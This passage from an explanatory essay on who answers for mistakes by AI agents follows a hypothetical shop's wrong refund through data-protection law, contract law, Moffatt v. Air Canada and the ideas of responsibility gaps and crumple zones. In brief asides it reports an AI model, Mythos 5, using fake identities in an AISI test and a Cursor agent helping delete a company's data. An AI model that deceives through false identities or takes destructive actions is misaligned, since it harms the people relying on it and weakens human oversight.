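Uber has received the largest penalty so far. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, describes how Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022. Persistently low ratings could end a driver's access permanently. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch regulator: "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." Uber has appealed, and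 no court has given a final ruling.

Companies also have to explain such decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a February 2025 ruling in which the CJEU required them to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that considers these a trade secret has to put that claim to a regulator or court rather than refuse to answer. A company whose log omits the agent's inputs could struggle to give this explanation.

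The law may change. The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains, and Rijo reports that the European Commission has tried to change that reading. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that the member states had agreed on their position on simplifying data protection rules.

### When a person's involvement counts

If the shop's agent made significant decisions about people, the shop might cite its reviewer as proof that those decisions weren't fully automated. Several laws now set conditions for that defense.

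In the UK, new rules on automated decision-making took effect on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, explains in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that for involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the result. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement.

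The ICO also says a person must step in before the company applies the decision and while it can still change. In an agent pipeline, that means before the commit point. Designing or building the system doesn't count, because that happens before there is any particular person to decide about. The shop's administrator therefore couldn't supply the human involvement at step 0.

However, the ICO doesn't regard a system as making its own decision when it only applies a simple rule that a person has set. Its example is a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. This is close to the difference between narrow and broad grants, because a card rule settles each case in advance, while a $500 limit leaves the agent to choose who gets the money. The boundary can be hard to draw. For example, suspending every driver below a certain rating looks like a simple rule, but ratings are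 also evaluations of a person's work, and the Dutch regulator treated Uber's suspensions as automated decisions.

California's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules apply to decisions in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare.

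Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding the systems' limits, overriding their output and stopping them. Makers must also take account of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires companies to assign oversight of these systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

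The table treats the refund as if each law covered it.

| Law | Main question | Result for the shop's reviewer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Was a person meaningfully involved in this decision? | Probably not, without the complaint on the screen | In force since February 5, 2026 |
| California's rules | Did technology replace or substantially replace a human decision? | Probably yes, for the same reason | Duties begin January 1, 2027 |
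| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Can people effectively oversee the system? | Probably not, with that screen | Applies from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in products |

The shop would pass a test of authority alone, because the reviewer had the authority to refuse. It fails these tests because the reviewer had four seconds and almost no information. Under Article 14, that would count mainly against whoever designed the screen.

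Reviewers who habitually agree with a system can also undermine the defense. Data Protection Report (2019) describes earlier ICO advice that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they really assessed its output. The testers in Anthropic's study rarely refused dangerous commands, so a record of approval is weak evidence that a reviewer assessed the command.

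The UK position isn't settled. The ICO closed its consultation on the draft on May 29, and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions is to follow (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

### Contracts and promises made by software

Some laws assign responsibility without requiring a decision. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

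Suppose the shop's purchasing agent orders 50 coffee machines from a supplier's ordering system. The shop could owe the supplier for all 50, although nobody at either company chose the order. Both laws were written when electronic agents followed fixed instructions, so the outcome is less certain when a language model goes beyond what its user authorized. A court might treat the order as the shop's because the shop deployed the agent, or it might ask whether the supplier had reason to suspect a mistake.

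In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's actual policy, given on another page of its website, didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

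This tribunal's reasoning fits Reed's complaint well, although its decisions don't bind other courts and the chatbot only gave information. The tribunal didn't need to find out which part of the chatbot had gone wrong, and Reed shouldn't have to either. The shop can't refuse to refund $40 on the ground that its subagent found somebody else's order.

### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

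Philosophers and social scientists studied these problems long before language models. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what the others did, and blaming the whole organization, because that can let every individual escape responsibility.

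Thompson's alternative was to judge each person separately. Officials are responsible for an outcome to the extent that their acts or omissions helped cause it and they weren't acting in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is a poor excuse if they should have known better.

In the refund case, the administrator and the reviewer both helped cause the loss and neither knew about the mix-up, but they differ in what they should have known. Nobody would expect the administrator to foresee Reid's order in particular, but similar names are common, and a search that covers every customer's orders will sometimes return the wrong one. The reviewer could have asked for more information, though it's hard to blame them for missing a name that wasn't on the screen.

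Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. If the machine changes its behavior by learning, both may have too little control for this to be fair. Matthias concluded that we must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do.

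The argument depends on how precisely people must be able to predict an error. Although nobody could have predicted that the subagent would confuse Reed with Reid that day, the shop could easily have predicted mistakes of that kind, and it could have checked for them or kept the agent away from refunds. That seems enough to hold the shop responsible. A better example of a gap in responsibility would be Mythos 5's use of fake identities in AISI's test, though AISI accepted that its own choices had contributed.

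Even when a responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame, organizations often blame somebody anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the person blamed to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This person takes the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system's reputation.

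One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts blamed largely on its operators. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator light in the control room led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The shop's reviewer was in a similar position, because the screen showed a refund request but not whose order it was.

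The reviewer is the obvious crumple zone in this pipeline, the person likely to be blamed for a failure that began elsewhere. The log records a staff number next to the approval, but no employee's name next to the search that returned the wrong order. If the shop asked only who approved the refund, it would identify the reviewer but probably leave the cause of the mistake in place.

### Causing the loss, being at fault and paying for it

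Much of the disagreement comes from confusing who helped cause a loss, who is at fault for it, and who owes money for it. Someone can help cause a loss without being at fault, and someone can owe money without being at fault or having helped cause the loss. The last column of the table covers ordinary commercial practice, which varies between countries and contracts.

| Party | Helped cause the loss? | At fault? | Likely to pay? |
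|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Yes, by giving the agent the power to issue refunds | Perhaps, for letting it search every customer's orders | No, though there could be consequences at work |
| Reviewer | Yes, since a refusal would have stopped the payment | Slightly, for approving without enough information | No, for the same reason |
| Shop | Yes, by running the pipeline | Probably, for not comparing the names | Yes |
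| Model developer | Yes, if the model rather than the search tool picked the wrong order | Depends on how common the error is and what it told customers | Rarely, because contracts usually limit its liability |
| Payment service | Yes, by posting the refund | No, since the request was valid | No |

Reid isn't in the table because Reid didn't cause the refund or do anything wrong. But in most legal systems, someone who receives money by mistake has to return it, so Reid may be the only person who owes the shop $420. The shop also owes Reed $40 for the broken order, regardless of how anyone at the shop performed.

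These payments have to add up to the actual loss, but causal shares don't always add up to 100%. Even if a Shapley value makes them do so, a 45% share for an engineer's search doesn't mean the engineer did anything to justify a $189 bill.

Assigning responsibility by role works best for compensation. Reed can complain to the shop without waiting for anyone to replay the run, and the shop has a reason to fix the pipeline because it bears the cost. Following the trace works better for deciding fault inside the company, where punishing whoever holds a role could mean disciplining a reviewer for a bad search.

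PocketOS's position was probably similar. The car rental companies were its customers, so they would likely have asked PocketOS for compensation, even if Railway's tokens and Cursor's agent contributed to the deletion. PocketOS could then try to recover some of the cost from its suppliers, and a trace would be useful evidence.

### Dividing the duties in advance

Singapore assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), introduces the IMDA framework and says that humans are "ultimately accountable". IMDA divides the work within an organization. Senior leaders choose what agents may be used for and which data they can reach. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Security teams set basic protections and look for weaknesses, and the employees who use an agent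 follow policies and report problems.

The consulting firm PwC divides responsibility for an agent system that drafts sections of internal reports. One person, the use case owner, is accountable for the system's suitability and proper human oversight. A risk team advises on access, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and subject experts review each draft before anyone relies on it. This division seems sensible because the experts receive the whole text and are competent to find errors in it.

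Companies also have to divide responsibilities among themselves. IMDA advises organizations to settle matters such as security, performance guarantees and data protection in their contracts with suppliers. If a supplier won't provide enough control, such as logs of an agent's tool calls, the organization should consider another product or give the agent less to do. These contracts determine who pays in the end, but they can't take away a customer's rights against the shop.

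Britain's ICO similarly holds that organizations remain responsible for data protection in any agent they develop, deploy or integrate. It recognizes that roles may be unclear in a long supply chain. Under data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the shop's agent chose by itself to send Reed's complaint to an outside analysis service, it might be unclear which role that service had. The ICO (2026) plans dedicated guidance on agents in 2026/27.

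According to Inside Privacy, the ICO also thinks making end users responsible for governing agents won't always work, so suppliers may have to build in more controls before release. For example, each Railway customer could learn to choose a narrower token, but Railway could protect all of them at once by making narrower tokens the default.

Dividing duties in advance can easily leave someone with a duty but not the means to perform it. Suppose the shop makes its reviewer responsible for every wrong refund and expects 1,000 reviews a day. People typically took 23 seconds per review in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, so the day's reviews would take more than six hours of continuous reading. If the shop allows two hours, the reviewer has about seven seconds for each refund. The reviewer becomes a crumple zone, held accountable for wrong refunds without enough time to catch them.

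IMDA anticipates some of this, since it wants reviewers to have training, relevant expertise and clear requests. But it also recommends using data analysis to find reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from the norm, as a possible sign of compromised oversight. This could make the problem worse, because where almost everyone approves everything, the outlier could be the one person who reads the requests. The ICO's 2019 advice is a useful safeguard, because it asked for reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalize them for overriding the system.

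The shop could therefore make the reviewer responsible for judging whether a refund suits the complaint, as long as the screen shows both and the reviewer has time to read them. The product team would be responsible for comparing the names, and the administrator for reconsidering the agent's limits every few months. Whoever sets the daily target should be responsible for refunds that go wrong because nobody had time to read them.
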